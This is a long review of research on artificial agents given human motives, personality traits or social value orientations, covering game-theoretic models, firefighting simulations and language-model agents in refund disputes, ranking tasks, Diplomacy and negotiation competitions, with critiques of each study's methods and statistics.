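With these payoffs, the game is a true dilemma only for agents whose I* is above 3.5. For agents whose I* is below 1.5, cooperation is always the better choice, and between those values the game has two equilibria. If I* is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 4, only a sixth of agents face a true dilemma. Merrick and Shafi note that this fraction is close to an estimate by biologists, who argued that true Prisoner's Dilemmas are rare in nature because individuals value the same outcomes differently.

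Merrick and Shafi then simulated 100 pairs of agents, each pair playing 30 games in a row. Every agent began with a random probability of cooperating, and a choice became more likely when its perceived payoff was above the agent's average. Pairs with high I* ended in mutual defection. Some achievement pairs settled on cooperation and others on defection, depending on their initial probabilities of cooperating. Cooperation became more common as I* fell, until all pairs cooperated. When an agent with an I* of 3.9 met one with 1.1, the first exploited the second. These results follow from the algebra, so they confirm that the model works as intended but are not evidence of whether people with these motives behave this way.

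### How people with the three motives played

As evidence about people, Merrick and Shafi cite a 1968 experiment by the psychologist K. W. Terhune, who classified people by their strongest motive and had pairs with the same motive play the Prisoner's Dilemma. When both players cooperated in the first round, achievement pairs went on to cooperate jointly in 46.8 per cent of later outcomes and power pairs in 9.4 per cent. Two people choosing at random would both cooperate a quarter of the time.

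The difference between achievement and power fits the model. A good first round should make an achievement agent more confident in its partner, whereas a power agent would defect anyway. But the model fails for affiliation. Merrick and Shafi's account gives no sample size and no figure for affiliation pairs, but it describes the achievement pairs' share as the highest. So affiliation pairs cooperated less than achievement pairs, although the model predicts they would always cooperate. The defensiveness that Langner and Winter noted in affiliative people may explain this, since a partner in this game can exploit anyone who cooperates.

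In a richer game, however, affiliation was associated with cooperation. *Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas* reports on 201 people who played a version of the board game *Settlers of Catan* in which using oil caused spills that damaged the whole island. Observers counted the players' statements in favour of cooperation or selfishness. Players with a stronger "functional" affiliation motive encouraged cooperation more (a standardised coefficient of 0.25). The coefficient for a "dysfunctional" power motive was −0.14, which could be due to chance. Catan players talk throughout the game, as language-model agents usually do, while the suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot communicate.

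### What the affiliation agent wants

The model's main weakness is that its affiliation agent cooperates for the wrong reason. The formula does not include the partner's payoff. The agent cooperates because it prefers small payoffs, and cooperating gives it a smaller payoff than defecting. Its column in the table contains the same four numbers as the power agent's in reverse order. Its favourite outcome is to be exploited. It also prefers mutual defection (3.2) to mutual cooperation (2.2), so two affiliation agents face a dilemma of their own, in which each prefers to cooperate and both end up with the outcome they like less.

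The same preference causes crashes in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Suppose a driver gets 4 for driving on while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 2 for swerving alone and 1 for a collision. An agent with an I* of 1.2 values the collision at 3.8, more than any other outcome, so if it expects the other driver to drive on, it drives on too. Merrick and Shafi acknowledge that this strategy backfires, and compare it to the behaviour of people high in affiliation who avoid conflict so much that they miss chances to cooperate. The comparison is odd, because an agent that chooses a head-on collision is not avoiding conflict. They also grant that the affiliation case in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be less instructive about people, though it is useful to engineers who want cooperative agents.

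### Firefighting teams

Later models added the number of other agents nearby to the formula. Arukgoda, Lakshika and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Agents Inspired by Human Motivation Psychology for Teamwork in Hazardous Environments*, simulated teams of 12 firefighters in a village on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each job had a value, from 1 for clearing fuel around a slow-burning tree to 13 for putting out a burning house. Power agents preferred high-value jobs with nobody nearby, achievement agents preferred medium-value jobs with one or two others nearby, and affiliation agents preferred low-value jobs with three or more. An agent could set its motive aside to deal with a fire in the next cell or, where jobs needed two agents, to help a colleague.

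The researchers tested 28 mixes of motives and ran each 20,000 times. Teams of only affiliation agents saved the most when fire spread slowly, but faster fires required other motives. When saving a house or tree took two agents, the best teams for faster fires included some power agents and a larger number of achievement agents. When one agent was enough, power agents were more useful, and a combination of power and achievement did best at the highest speeds.

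These results depend heavily on the values the researchers gave the jobs. Preventive jobs had values of only 1 to 3, so affiliation agents spent their time on prevention, which works well against a slow fire. If preventive jobs had been given the highest values, the power agents would have done them. The simulation still shows that the same motive can help in one situation and hurt in another, without any change in the agent.

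Arukgoda and colleagues also counted how often agents had to act against their motive. They expected power agents to do so least in fast fires that needed no teamwork, because these fires created plenty of high-value jobs. Instead, power agents did so often. The formula for power favoured isolated jobs as well as high-value ones, and these preferences conflicted because a fast fire creates jobs close together.

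### Giving weight to the partner's payoff

An affiliation agent that likes company still need not care how the others fare. Psychologists measure that concern as social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. They usually express it as an angle, φ. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022), which applies the idea to a car deciding whether to yield to a pedestrian, gives the formula:

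total value = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff

At 0° only the agent's own payoff counts, at 90° only the other's, and at 45° both count equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when φ is above about 27°, where 2 sin φ is greater than cos φ. On the standard scale, people between about 22° and 57° count as prosocial. Those above that range are altruistic, those between −12° and 22° individualistic, and those below −12° competitive, meaning that they will give up some of their own payoff to put the other person at a disadvantage.

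An agent with a social value orientation of 45° cooperates as reliably as Merrick and Shafi's affiliation agent but prefers mutual cooperation to every other outcome. However, social value orientation is not one of McClelland's motives. A high angle looks more like the wish to care for others than like affiliation, a distinction Chierchia and colleagues drew. A negative angle looks like the competitive side of power, and no angle corresponds to achievement.

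Researchers build orientation into agents in different ways. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes agents that learn by trial and error and have a target angle for how rewards should divide between themselves and the group. They receive an intrinsic reward that depends on how close the actual division is to the target. A target of 45° is a preference for equality. Mutual defection, with 2 points each, meets this target as well as mutual cooperation, with 3 each, so only the agent's ordinary reward makes mutual cooperation better.

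### Language-model agents with a social value orientation

A researcher can describe the orientation to a language model in words. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) explained the measure to language-model players of Port of Mars, a resource game, and gave each player an angle to represent. Players with low angles rejected more trades than players with high angles, and they asked for more than they offered far more often. In McClelland's terms, this looks like the hard bargaining that psychologists associate with power, though nobody gave the players a power motive.

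Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Interest*, built a more elaborate agent. It keeps scores for eight desires, and *Appendix of Beyond Self-Interest* (2026) lists them as comfort, joyfulness, spiritual satisfaction, recognition, control, superiority, achievement and confidence. Achievement and something like power are on the list, but friendship is not. Concern for others enters through the orientation instead. At each step the agent estimates how satisfied it is and how satisfied the others are, and calculates its current angle:

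current angle = arctan(others' satisfaction ÷ own satisfaction)

The language model then proposes several activities and predicts their effects. The agent chooses the one that best satisfies its own desires while keeping the angle within the range for its type. The angle depends on how satisfied the agent and the others are, so it measures what the agent wants only indirectly. If the agent's satisfaction is 3 and the others' is 4, the angle is 53°. If bad luck reduces the agent's satisfaction to 1, the angle rises to 76° and the agent looks more altruistic, although it cares about the others no more than before.

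Lin and colleagues ran the agents on four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, in simulated schools, workplaces and families. Other language models rated how human-like the agents' behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 5. The agents averaged 4.82 at school, 4.05 at work and 3.95 in the family, compared with 3.94, 3.18 and 3.58 for the best of four earlier designs. But the judges knew each agent's personality type and rated what was natural for someone of that type. The new agents also had instructions to act in line with their type at every step. Their high scores therefore show that they followed the description well, which is a weaker result than showing that they behaved like people.

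The cooperation rates are more informative. In a dormitory with two students, 15 per cent of altruistic agents' actions were cooperative, compared with 22 per cent for prosocial agents. In a class election, the rates were 56 per cent for altruistic agents and 28 per cent for prosocial agents. With the agents' types unchanged, the different setting nearly quadrupled the altruistic agents' rate and reversed the order of the two types. Lin and colleagues attribute the increase to greater social visibility and shared incentives, but an election may also simply offer more occasions to cooperate. Each scenario ran only five times, for six steps each time.

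*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) directly compared language models with people in the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever ends the game takes three quarters of it. If neither player has ended it after six turns, they get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other. Eight models played first without a profile, then with 56 profiles from human players. Each profile contained six earlier choices about dividing points, the Social Value Orientation angle calculated from them, the angle's label and an instruction to act accordingly.

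Higher angles generally made the models less likely to stop. The exception was the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where prosocial profiles made stopping slightly more likely. A player who cares about both players' payoffs should stop there, because passing leaves both with zero, so the models did more than associate "prosocial" with passing. The profiles also brought the models' choices closer to people's, reducing the average error by 25 per cent in the first version and 36 per cent in the second. Even so, in the first version, random choices matched people's choices better than six of the eight models did.

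Saponara and colleagues measured the models' own orientation using the standard choices and no profile. This orientation did not predict how the models played the game by default, and it changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. A model can therefore act out a stated preference quite consistently without having a stable preference of its own.

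### Predictions for a language-model agent

A researcher could test these models' predictions by giving a language-model agent a motive and having it play a series of games. The table applies the formulas to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, with the payoffs above.

| What the agent expects its partner to do | Power (I* = 3.8) | Achievement (I* = 3.3) | Affiliation (I* = 1.2) | Orientation of 45° |
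|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Chicken: swerve | Drive on | Swerve | Swerve | No preference |
| Chicken: drive on | Swerve | Swerve | Drive on | Swerve |

One game is not enough to identify an agent's motive. Cooperating with a cooperative partner fits three of the four columns. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, warn against assuming that an agent's actions directly reflect its personal rewards, because different wishes can produce the same behaviour. An agent's response to a defecting partner distinguishes achievement from affiliation. The game of Chicken distinguishes an agent that likes small payoffs from one that cares about its partner.

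*The Role of Implicit Motives in Strategic Decision-Making* (Merrick, 2015) makes similar predictions for agents that learn as they play. Achievement agents would treat cooperators and defectors differently, power agents would defect against everyone, and affiliation agents would cooperate with everyone. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers have to clear a blocked road, and each can dig or stay in the car. The power agent would leave the digging to a partner with a different motive, and the achievement agent would dig regardless of what the partner does. The affiliation agent would prefer outcomes in which both drivers make the same choice.

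In the achievement column, the same agent matches its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma but always swerves in Chicken, with no change in I*. Similarly, if an agent concedes more in a ranking task than in a refund dispute, its motive may be the same and only the payoffs different. To show that the task had changed the motive, a researcher would have to keep the payoffs the same in both tasks.

Changing only the partner's payoffs would test whether an agent cares about its partner. If cooperating still took 1 point from the agent but gave the partner half a point instead of 2, an agent at 45° should switch from cooperating to defecting, because the threshold would rise from 27° to 63°. Merrick and Shafi's affiliation agent should keep cooperating, since its formula doesn't include the partner's payoff. The test would be stricter if the prompt conveyed the motive only through earlier choices,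 without a label or an instruction to act on it.

An agent that followed any of these formulas would also play the same way however the game was described, whether as a negotiation or a joint project. Researchers can check whether language models do this by giving them the same payoffs under different descriptions.

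## The experiment that gave one agent four kinds of conversation

Han and colleagues gave an agent the same personality prompt in four kinds of conversation: small talk, a refund dispute, a ranking task and an exchange with someone in distress. Their study appears to be the only one so far that applies McClelland's three motives to conversations between language-model agents.

### Prompts, partners and tasks

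Each prompt described an agent as high or low on one Big Five trait, mostly through a list of adjectives, without specifying the other four traits. An agent high in agreeableness was kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting and empathetic, while one low in it was critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious and hostile. An agent high in neuroticism was anxious, moody and insecure, while one low in it was calm, relaxed and confident. With five traits, two levels and four tasks, there were 40 combinations.

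The partner, which Han and colleagues call a neutral baseline, never had a personality prompt. It always played the opposite role to the agent being tested, asking the questions in small talk, selling the goods in the dispute and needing comfort in the empathetic exchange. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show how an agent without a personality prompt would act as the buyer or the comforter, and the team reports no conversations between two such agents.

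The refund dispute comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of role-played disputes. A buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes the order was correct and that the shop allows no refunds. Each has learned that the other posted a damaging review. An expert in dispute resolution helped write the scenario, which was meant to provoke strong emotions and entrenched positions. Han and colleagues gave the personality prompt to the buyer because buyers tend to show a wider range of emotion.

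The ranking task, which is about saving art from a fire, comes from research by Artstein, Traum and colleagues. In *Listen to My Body*, they studied whether people are more open to influence from a robot or a virtual human after some friendly conversation with it. Their experiment had one scenario for getting acquainted and three for sharing information and persuasion. Han and colleagues cut the list of artworks from 15 to five and labelled the task achievement, although its original purpose was closer to what McClelland's followers would code as power.

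### Measuring how far an agent gives way

The team measured cooperation in the dispute and the ranking task by whether the pair reached an agreement and by concession, which they calculated differently in each task.

In the dispute, concession was 100 per cent minus the percentage of the price that the buyer wanted refunded. A buyer who began by demanding a full refund and later asked for 60 per cent had conceded 40 per cent. This measure excludes the rest of the deal, so a buyer who insisted on a full refund but offered to delete the review and apologise would score zero.

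In the ranking task, concession was the sum of rank differences:

concession at round t = Σ |starting rank − rank at round t|

The sum runs over the five artworks. The agent with the personality prompt always started with the order A, B, C, D, E, and its partner always started with the reverse. Suppose that after a few rounds the agent proposes B, D, C, A, E.

| Artwork | Starting rank | Rank now | Difference |
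|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6 |

An agent that adopted its partner's list completely would score 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 12, the highest possible score. An agent that only swapped two neighbouring items would score 2, and a list in random order would score 8 on average.

The formula doesn't include the partner's list, so it measures how far an agent has moved but not how much closer it has come to its partner. If the agent only swaps A and B, it scores 2, but the distance between its new list and its partner's, calculated the same way, is still 12. The swap is a concession in a weaker sense, since both agents now put B above A.

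### Agreement and concessions

The pairs rarely settled the dispute and usually agreed on a ranking.

| Trait in the prompt | Dispute, high | Dispute, low | Ranking, high | Ranking, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

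The simple averages of these figures are 7 per cent for the dispute and 65 per cent for the ranking task. The lowest rate in the ranking task, 30 per cent, is above the highest in the dispute.

Agreeableness had the clearest effect on concessions. Highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 per cent of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable buyers and highly neurotic buyers stayed below 10 per cent for most of the conversation. Buyers with prompts about openness or extraversion ended at about 20 to 25 per cent. In the ranking task, agents high in agreeableness or openness moved 6 to 7 points from their starting lists, and agents low in those traits moved less than 3. Agreeable agents conceded more in both tasks, which suggests that the trait has a fairly stable effect on concessions.

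But conceding did not reliably produce agreement. Buyers with openness prompts gave up at least a fifth of the refund and never settled. The most generous buyers settled only one dispute in five. An agreement also needs the seller's consent, and Han and colleagues did not report how much the seller conceded.

In the ranking task, we can partly work out how much each agent moved. The two starting lists are 12 points apart, so the agents must move at least 12 points in total to agree on a list. Disagreeable agents moved less than 3 points on average and still reached agreement 70 per cent of the time, so the unprompted partner must have done most of the moving. The high agreement rate therefore reflects a flexible partner as well as a cooperative agent. The same kind of partner seems to have been much less flexible as a seller.

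Han and colleagues do not name the language model or give the number of conversations in either the February 2026 preprint or the March workshop proceedings. Every agreement rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten conversations for each combination. The group's earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?* (Han, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), supports this guess. They used the same small talk and refund dispute with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and ran ten trials of each scenario.

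If the guess is right, the pairs agreed in 7 of 100 disputes and 65 of 100 ranking conversations. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so with this model and set-up, the task affected whether agents agreed.

This dispute does not always produce a low agreement rate, though. Only about 18 per cent of the human pairs in *KODIS* failed to agree. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) ran the same dispute 250 times with each of four models, giving every agent a full personality profile. No agent walked away in the conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but one did in 18 per cent of those with GPT-4.1-mini, 22 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 53 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. All the other conversations ended in a deal.

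The 2025 study stopped disputes after ten turns. If the 2026 experiment did the same, some of its negotiations may also have failed because they ran out of turns. In the simulations by Kwon and colleagues, agents needed an average of between 6.6 and 11.6 rounds, depending on the model.

### Traits whose effect reversed

Two personality traits appeared to affect agreement in opposite ways depending on the task. Highly neurotic agents agreed far more often than calm ones when ranking artworks (90 per cent against 30), but less often in the refund dispute (0 against 10). Extraverts also agreed more often than introverts in the ranking task (80 per cent against 40) and less often in the dispute (10 against 20). If a trait really helps agreement in an achievement task and hinders it in a power task, the personality prompt alone can't explain what the agent does, which would matter a great deal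 for the theory.

The evidence for the reversals is much weaker than the evidence for the overall gap between the tasks. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the trait made no difference. Assuming again ten conversations per combination, that probability in the ranking task is about 0.02 for neuroticism (9 agreements against 3) and about 0.17 for extraversion (8 against 4). In the dispute, calm and neurotic buyers differ by one agreement, as do introverts and extraverts. Even the advantage of agreeable buyers, 2 agreements against 0, has a probability of about 0.47.

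Testing five traits in two tasks also means making ten comparisons. If no trait had an effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons could give a p-value of 0.02 or lower up to about 18 per cent of the time. The safest reading is that neuroticism may have affected agreement in the ranking task, and that the dispute had too few agreements to show an effect in either direction.

There is also some reason to doubt the labels for neuroticism. In the team's word counts for small talk, highly neurotic agents, which were instructed to be anxious, moody and insecure, used "I" less than calm ones (5.2 per cent of words against 9.2) and fewer words for negative emotions (2.5 against 4.3). People higher in neuroticism use words such as "I" and "me" more often, according to *Mining and analysing online social networks*. The high and low columns for this trait may have been swapped. There is no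 evidence of the same error in the agreement results, but if it occurred there for the ranking task alone, calm agents would have agreed more often in both tasks and the reversal would disappear. That would also fit the team's summary of the dispute, that emotionally stable agents are more willing to compromise.

The paper's text contains one definite error. Han and colleagues write that agents low in extraversion settled around 10 per cent of disputes, fewer than highly agreeable agents, but their table gives 20 per cent for both groups.

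### Words, personality ratings and emotion

To analyse the agents' language, the team used only the LIWC word categories that earlier research had linked to the Big Five. That research was *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis, Oostrom and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 31 samples and 85,724 people. Its strongest correlations between a trait and a word category were only 0.08 to 0.14. The agents differed far more sharply, with those high in agreeableness using more than twice as many positive emotion words as those low in it.

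The task, by contrast, had almost no effect on these counts. For highly agreeable agents, positive emotion words made up 10.3 per cent of the text in small talk, the dispute and the empathetic exchange, and 10.4 per cent in the ranking task. For disagreeable agents, the figure was 4.6 per cent in small talk and the dispute, and 4.7 per cent in the other two tasks. Disagreeable agents also swore at the same rate, 1.0 per cent, in every task, including the one where they were supposed to comfort someone. Only sentence length changed noticeably. Agents high in openness, for example, averaged 18.0 words per sentence in small talk and 15.7 in the dispute.

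Han and colleagues suggest that LIWC showed little variation because each trait relies on a different set of word categories. That makes it hard to compare traits, but it doesn't explain why the count in each category barely changed for the same trait across four very different conversations. These word counts give almost no support to the claim that the agents' language varied with the social goal.

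In the 2025 study, by contrast, introverted agents used tentative words at a rate of 2.88 per cent in small talk and 1.26 per cent in the dispute. Under Schultheiss's formula for estimating the power motive from word counts, that drop alone would raise an agent's estimated power motive by nearly half a standard deviation. Extraverted agents used slightly more words from LIWC's power category in the dispute than in small talk (1.62 per cent against 1.30), but introverted agents used fewer (0.32 against 0.55). If the dispute brought out a power motive in every agent, we would expect both groups to use more of these words, although a list of power words is a much cruder measure than motive imagery.

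The team also used two automatic methods to assess personality. One was a classifier that labels each utterance as high or low on a trait. Kazameini, Fatehi and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Personality Trait Detection Using Bagged SVM over BERT Word Embedding Ensembles* and trained it on essays of about 650 words. It was right 59.03 per cent of the time, compared with 51.43 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. A single chat message gives it much less text to work with.

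With this classifier, Han and colleagues could tell high from low prompts most easily in small talk, and less easily in the dispute and the ranking task. The 2025 study had found an extreme case of the same pattern. In small talk, the classifier labelled 97.5 per cent of the extraverts' utterances and 50 per cent of the introverts' as extraverted. In the dispute, it labelled 68 per cent of each group's utterances as extraverted. Yet people who watched videos of agents from the two scenarios, with voices and gestures added, rated the extraverts as clearly more extraverted than the introverts. Most said the words had influenced them more than the gestures or tone of voice. The classifier may therefore have missed differences that people can hear.

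The other judge was a language model that rated the speaker from 1 to 5 on each trait, given the whole conversation and the task it came from. A language model also rated the emotion in each conversation for valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is).

| Task | Valence | Arousal | Difference between high and low prompts, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Positive | High | Clear |
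| Refund dispute | Negative | Moderate | Weak or partial |
| Ranking task | Moderate, with mixed emotions | Moderate | Clear |
| Empathetic dialogue | Positive | Low | Weak or partial |

On the ranking task, the language-model judge detected clear differences, while the classifier detected reduced ones. Han and colleagues rely mainly on the language model and conclude that personality shows most in cooperative conversations and least in competitive or emotionally sensitive ones. They include emotionally sensitive conversations to account for the empathetic dialogue, which they had labelled the most cooperative of the four tasks. Cooperation alone therefore explains the pattern no better than the motive labels do.

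They also report that personality was clearest where the emotional tone was more positive. The empathetic dialogue is again an exception, since its tone was positive but the differences were weak. A simpler explanation may be that consoling someone leaves little room for variety. A partner who has failed an exam again needs sympathy, and an agent that follows the task will offer some regardless of its prompt. Small talk about free time constrains the agent's answers much less.

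The language-model judge has another weakness. Its instructions define low agreeableness as harsh and critical and high agreeableness as kind, cooperative and empathetic, and all five words also appear in the agents' prompts. An agent told to be kind gets a high score for seeming kind, which mostly shows that it followed its prompt. This is less of a problem when comparing tasks, because the prompt was the same in all four and so can't by itself explain why a trait was easier to see in one conversation than in another.

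### What changed along with the motive

Keeping the prompt constant is the main strength of the design. But the dispute differed from the ranking task in more than anger and low cooperation.

| | Refund dispute | Ranking task |
|---|---|---|
| Motive label | Power | Achievement |
| Roles | Buyer and seller | Members of a team |
| What is at stake | The buyer's money and both sides' reputations | Artworks that neither agent owns |
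| Starting point | A quarrel over the order, with a damaging review | Opposite lists, but no quarrel |
| What they must settle | Refund, review and apology | One order of five items |

Any of the lower rows could explain why agents agreed so much less often in the dispute. People don't need a power motive to refuse a bad deal from someone they think has cheated them. Hale and colleagues distinguish disputes, which concern something that has already gone wrong, from ordinary deal-making, which concerns a possible gain. In a comparable collection of deal-making conversations, 3.5 per cent of human pairs failed to agree, compared with 18 per cent in the disputes. Both are negotiations, so under the 2026 scheme both would presumably count as power tasks.

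The experiment never varied the motive alone. A researcher could do this by keeping the jersey, the price and the reviews the same and changing only what the buyer most wants: to get the better of the seller, to restore good relations or to find the best possible solution. If the buyer's concessions then changed in the direction expected for each motive, the motive would be a plausible cause.

Some of the prompts also include wishes that overlap with the motives. "Warm" and "trusting" describe how someone high in affiliation might behave, and "assertive" is one of the adjectives for high extraversion. A highly agreeable buyer in the dispute therefore had something close to an affiliation instruction, even though the task was labelled power. That buyer conceded more than any other, which suggests that the prompt can outweigh what the task calls for. But the prompt also included "cooperative",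 so the buyer may simply have been following that instruction.

### Adaptation or inconsistency

Han and colleagues asked whether an agent that behaves differently from task to task is inconsistent or is adapting to the situation as people do. They see the shifts as coherent adaptations to the goals and emotions of each conversation, not random fluctuations. They report that friendly settings brought out extraversion and agreeableness, while the dispute brought out more neurotic and tense behaviour. They connect this adaptation with Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a person's typical range of momentary states.

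Some of their results support this reading. Agreeable agents conceded more than disagreeable ones in both tasks, while overall agreement depended heavily on the task. A person with a stable character would behave in roughly this way as circumstances changed. But to separate adaptation from inconsistency, a researcher also needs to know how much an agent varies when it repeats the same task with the same prompt. If a highly extraverted buyer concedes 5 per cent in one conversation and 60 in the next, an average of 20 to 25 per cent is weak evidence of its character. Han and colleagues report average concessions but not this variation.

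"Adaptation" also suggests that the change helps the agent, but there is little sign of that in the dispute. A buyer that ends nine out of ten conversations without a deal has not obviously adjusted well. The team says that further work must establish whether the changes serve a purpose, as changes in human behaviour do.

The researchers acknowledge that the unprompted partner may have influenced the conversations. They plan to pair agents with different personalities, add more social settings and compare the results with human conversations. They do not mention the number of conversations as a limitation.

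## Negotiation: assertiveness, warmth and concessions

Kwon and colleagues compared their simulated refund disputes with 248 disputes between human pairs. They matched the agents' mix of personalities and priorities to that of the human participants, so differences in that mix can't easily explain differences in behaviour. If agents become assertive and cold when the task is to get their way, they should do so in these disputes.

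### Anger and strategy in the refund dispute

A classifier scored each message for anger from 0 to 1. The models' anger scores below are the human average plus the gap Kwon and colleagues report.

| | Average anger | Walked away | Gap from people in strategy | Gap from people in related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 13% | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 22% | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 18% | 0.125 | 0.040 |
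| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 53% | 0.102 | 0.036 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0% | 0.018 | 0.046 |

All four models sounded angrier than people. This may be partly because the people were role-playing a dispute over a $75 jersey and had no real reason to be angry. The way anger rose and fell also varied less across disputes played by the same model than across human pairs, which differed widely.

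Angry wording was a poor guide to whether agents would settle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sounded the angriest and never walked away. In one of its disputes, the first messages from the buyer and the seller scored 0.93 and 0.98 for anger, yet the buyer eventually gave up the whole refund in exchange for an apology from the seller and the removal of both reviews. The measure that Han and colleagues used would record this as a 100 per cent concession, but the buyer had said that clearing its name mattered most, so it largely got what it wanted.

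The last two columns compare what the agents did with the words they used. Kwon and colleagues sorted each statement by strategy, such as appealing to the other side's interests, citing rules, or using "power", which in this scheme means threats and accusations. They then measured how much the mix of strategies differed between two disputes, from 0 (identical) to 1. A gap of zero means a model's dispute differs from a human one no more than two human disputes differ from each other. The word gap works the same way for six LIWC categories, including affiliation and power.

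Claude was the closest to people in strategy but the furthest from them in its use of affiliation and power words. The agents all differed from people in word use by similar amounts, so that ranking means little, but their differences in strategy varied more, and the two measures clearly don't go together. Counting an agent's affiliation and power words is therefore an unreliable way to find out how it bargains. The strategy labels are also imperfect, because GPT-4.1 assigned them and was right 81 per cent of the time on a sample of human disputes.

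### Friendly language in Diplomacy

Influence over others matters even more in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win outright. They negotiate in private, and their promises are not binding. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the tactics in 4,000 games between people.

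Players who built rapport, meaning trust and mutual understanding, tended to gain more supply centres that year (a correlation of 0.20). Discussing specific moves had a correlation of 0.24 with gains. Rapport still predicted larger gains after controlling for the other tactics and message length. In that analysis, compliments weren't detectably associated with gains, and reassurance was associated with smaller ones. Players in strong positions may find it easier to be friendly, so the correlation doesn't prove that rapport caused the gains.

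In one game, a player who had betrayed Russia admitted it, proposed a new alliance and suggested which cities Russia could attack, and Russia made the moves. The admission and the proposal were warm, but they served to direct Russia's armies.

To see how models would negotiate, Li and colleagues took 1,000 moments from these games and asked three small open models to reply to the last message a player had received. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters. After reading the replies, the researchers concluded that the models built little rapport. They relied on stock phrases about working together and rarely teased, joked or showed vulnerability. The models also mostly sounded certain, while human players often hedged or changed their minds.

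The models used words about social ties, commitment and authority roughly 1.4 to 2 times as often as people did. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning talked so much about its alliances that it often failed to propose a move. Despite using plenty of friendly words, the models seem to have lacked the personal, slightly untidy talk that players use to earn trust, and a single reply gives an agent little chance to earn it.

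Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which a player had gained ground. The training brought the models' tactics somewhat closer to people's, especially in their use of rapport, compliments and apologies. The team did not test whether the retrained models won more games.

### What warm and dominant agents earned

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026), so companies have a practical interest in which negotiating style works. The largest body of evidence comes from a competition at MIT, which Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) organised and describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They invited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then paired every agent with every other, for about 120,000 negotiations. GPT-4o-mini played all the agents, so only the instructions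 differed.

The agents negotiated a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. In the chair sale, any gain for one side was a loss for the other. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the issues that mattered less to them.

GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and one of the researchers checked a sample of the ratings. An entry called "The Art of the Deal", which told the agent to lie, threaten and never show weakness, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. "Mr. Nice Guy", which told the agent to thank its partner constantly, scored 95 for warmth and 25 for dominance. It also told the agent to offer $0 for a table it wanted to buy, so a warm manner can evidently go with an extreme demand.

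Vaccaro and colleagues used regression to estimate how each outcome changed with one score while the other stayed the same. As warmth rises from 0 to 100, the estimated chance of a deal rises from about 55 to 73 per cent in the chair sale, and from 57 to 73 per cent in the other two cases. Dominance made no detectable difference to whether agents reached a deal. The table shows how the results for the lease and the job offer changed with a 100-point rise in each score.

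| Outcome | Warmth up by 100 | Dominance up by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's points, counting failed negotiations | +259 | +29 (could be chance) |
| Agent's points when there was a deal | −61 | +41 |
| Both sides' points together when there was a deal | +1 (could be chance) | −11 |

For scale, an agent that scored 0 on both traits earned about 1,800 points per deal. So warm agents earned more overall but less per deal, while dominant agents earned more per deal and slightly reduced the total to be shared.

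In an invented example, two landlords each negotiate with 100 tenants. The warm landlord signs 73 leases worth 90 points each, and the cold one signs 57 worth 100 points each.

| | Leases signed | Points per lease | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm landlord | 73 | 90 | 6,570 |
| Cold landlord | 57 | 100 | 5,700 |

The cold landlord would need more than 115 points per lease to catch up. The result also depends on a failed negotiation being worth nothing. If another tenant were always available, the cold landlord would lose much less by holding out for better terms.

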